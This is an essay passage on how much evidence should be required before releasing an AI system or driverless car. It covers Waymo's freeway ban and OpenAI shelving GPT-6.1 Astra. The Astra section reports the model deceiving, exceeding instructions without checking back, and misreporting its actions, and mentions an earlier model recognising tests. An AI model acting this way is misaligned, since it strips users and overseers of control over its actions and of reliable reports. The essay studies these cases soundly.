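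Holding back a useful system also does harm, so the company should compare the assistant with what people would use in its place. Suppose the people who ask it about drug doses would otherwise search the web and find 30 dangerous doses a day instead of 10. Withholding the assistant would cause an extra 20,000 units of harm a day. Avoiding that harm is a good reason to release the assistant if B is the worst problem, but it doesn't outweigh the 100,000 units from C.

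### How much evidence a release needs

Companies rarely know the true failure rates, so they also have to decide how much evidence to require. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes, a wrong release and a needless delay. Let P be the probability, after testing, that the system is unsafe. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if

P × cost of wrong release ≤ (1 − P) × cost of needless delay

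If L is the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay, this becomes

P/(1 − P) ≤ 1/L

The left-hand side is the odds that the system is unsafe. These equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result. The company should therefore release the system only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

With L = 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower. The table shows how many random cases in a row a system must pass to meet that threshold, assuming an unsafe system fails at the given rate and an acceptable one fails half as often. The first column of results comes from Kaur, and the second uses the same formula.

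| Failure rate of unsafe system | Clean cases needed, L = 100 | Clean cases needed, L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 2,743 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 27,611 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 276,290 |

Treating a wrong release as 10,000 times worse only triples the number of test cases needed, while making the failure 100 times rarer multiplies that number by about 100. So people who disagree widely about how bad a disaster would be may still agree on roughly how much to test, if they agree on which failure rate would be unacceptable. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which at L = 100 is enough for a failure rate of 1 in 100 but far too few for the other two rates.

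The prior odds are easier to abuse. At the 1 in 100 rate, a developer who starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the system is unsafe needs 478 clean cases instead of 915. A developer who starts at about 1 percent needs none, because the odds are already low enough. Developers should have to justify their starting suspicion with evidence, such as how often earlier models turned out to have serious faults after passing the same tests.

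An L of 100 is also hard to reconcile with comparing a failure rate to half that rate. Suppose the unsafe system would do 100 units of harm, the acceptable one would do 50, and either would bring 60 units of benefit. If a delay lasts as long as the release would have, a wrong release does 40 units of net harm and a needless delay loses 10 units of net benefit, so L is only 4. For L to reach 100, the benefit would have to be about 50.5 units, so even the acceptable system would barely be worth releasing.

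A large L makes more sense when an unsafe system would do many times more harm than good. Halving such a system's failures would not make it acceptable, because it would have to fail far less often than that. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000 takes 463 cases without a failure, about half of Kaur's figure. The correction is worth making, but ordinary tests still can't reliably detect the rarest failures.

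### Waymo's average and the construction zones

Waymo's driverless taxis have a very good average safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. The company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

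KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and another appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers hold traffic back. The DMV said Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars repeatedly entered work zones where people and equipment were present. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. In June, TechCrunch reported that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 cars to stop them driving into highway construction zones.

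Waymo stressed that the incidents near the Route 101 site caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to the ban if the aim is to minimise injury crashes. Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes where comparable human drivers would have 100, so work-zone failures would have to cause 82 more to cancel the advantage.

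The result changes if a car that hits a road crew does far more harm than an average injury crash. If it did 50 times as much, fewer than two such crashes would cancel Waymo's advantage over those same miles. Nobody knows how often the incursions would have led to such a crash. The data behind the average also ended more than four months before the November incidents and isn't specific to freeway work zones.

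The DMV's reasoning is closer to applying a minimum standard for a particular group. Road workers face the danger but get nothing from the ride, and the safety of Waymo's passengers elsewhere doesn't make up for that. The incidents were also strong evidence that the earlier repair was incomplete. Three cars making the same mistake at one site suggests a fault common to the fleet, although conditions at the site may have contributed.

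The ban seems justified mainly because it was narrow and reversible. It left Waymo's cars on city streets, which probably preserved most of the benefit of the good average, and the DMV said it would lift the ban once Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. A ban on all driverless rides would have been much harder to defend. Waymo went further than the order required. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California.

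### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled a whole model in September 2026. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and exceeded people's instructions without checking back with them (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

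Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says people had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and one of whether it accurately reported its actions. OpenAI therefore seems to have required a minimum standard on certain behaviours, whatever the model's average performance.

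These two behaviours deserve more weight than their failure rates alone would give them. A model that works alone for hours can do more damage if it exceeds its instructions. A model that misreports its actions makes other failures harder to notice, so monitoring, which would normally be a reason to accept more risk, becomes less reliable.

Apollo Research had found that GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests, so the test results are also more convincing than an equally clear pass would have been. They don't show how often users would have met these failures, and the news reports don't give the size of the decline. A small decline on a short test might be due to chance.

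Withholding the model probably did less harm than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have, because people could still use GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement over it. The delay was also short. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz records in *AI #195* (2026) that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. When delay does little harm, L is high, which justifies acting on weaker evidence of danger.

### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

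AI companies' published policies on severe risks are based mostly on what a model can do, and much less on how often it fails. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these policies, lists nine companies that use capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for example in cyberattacks, at which a model needs stronger protection. The policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

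The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. These rules cap severe harm, but the cap depends on people's judgement of what is sufficient. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

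A model that reaches the highest level can still be released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. Under this approach, the most important evidence is how well the safeguards withstand attack. Only adversarial testing can measure this before release, and the pass rate in ordinary use has little bearing on it.

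Starting from capability makes sense for failures like those in pocket C, because no feasible random sample could show that their rate is low enough. But it can also let a company avoid saying what rate it would accept. Aviation regulators set lower maximum rates for more severe failures. For the assistant, a limit of 1,000 units of harm a day at each level of severity would allow one mild failure in 1,000 conversations, one serious failure in a million and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Pocket A would just meet its limit, while B would exceed its limit by a factor of ten and C by a factor of 100. The company could check the limit for mild failures with random tests, but it would need other evidence for catastrophic ones.

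Companies rarely publish enough to support such a calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a company continues certain kinds of training on its most advanced models. The long-term aim is a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI admits that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

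The law also treats single severe events separately. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A high pass rate does not exempt a developer from the law. The act mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, so they decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

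In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The evidence threshold gives a reason to agree. A company loses revenue from a needless delay, while other people bear much of the harm from a catastrophic release. If the true L is 100 but the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from a wrong release, its own L is 10. It would then require 458 clean cases at the 1 in 100 rate, instead of the 915 required under the true L. An independent regulator could set L for the public as a whole, though it might be too cautious if people blamed it for disasters but not for delays.
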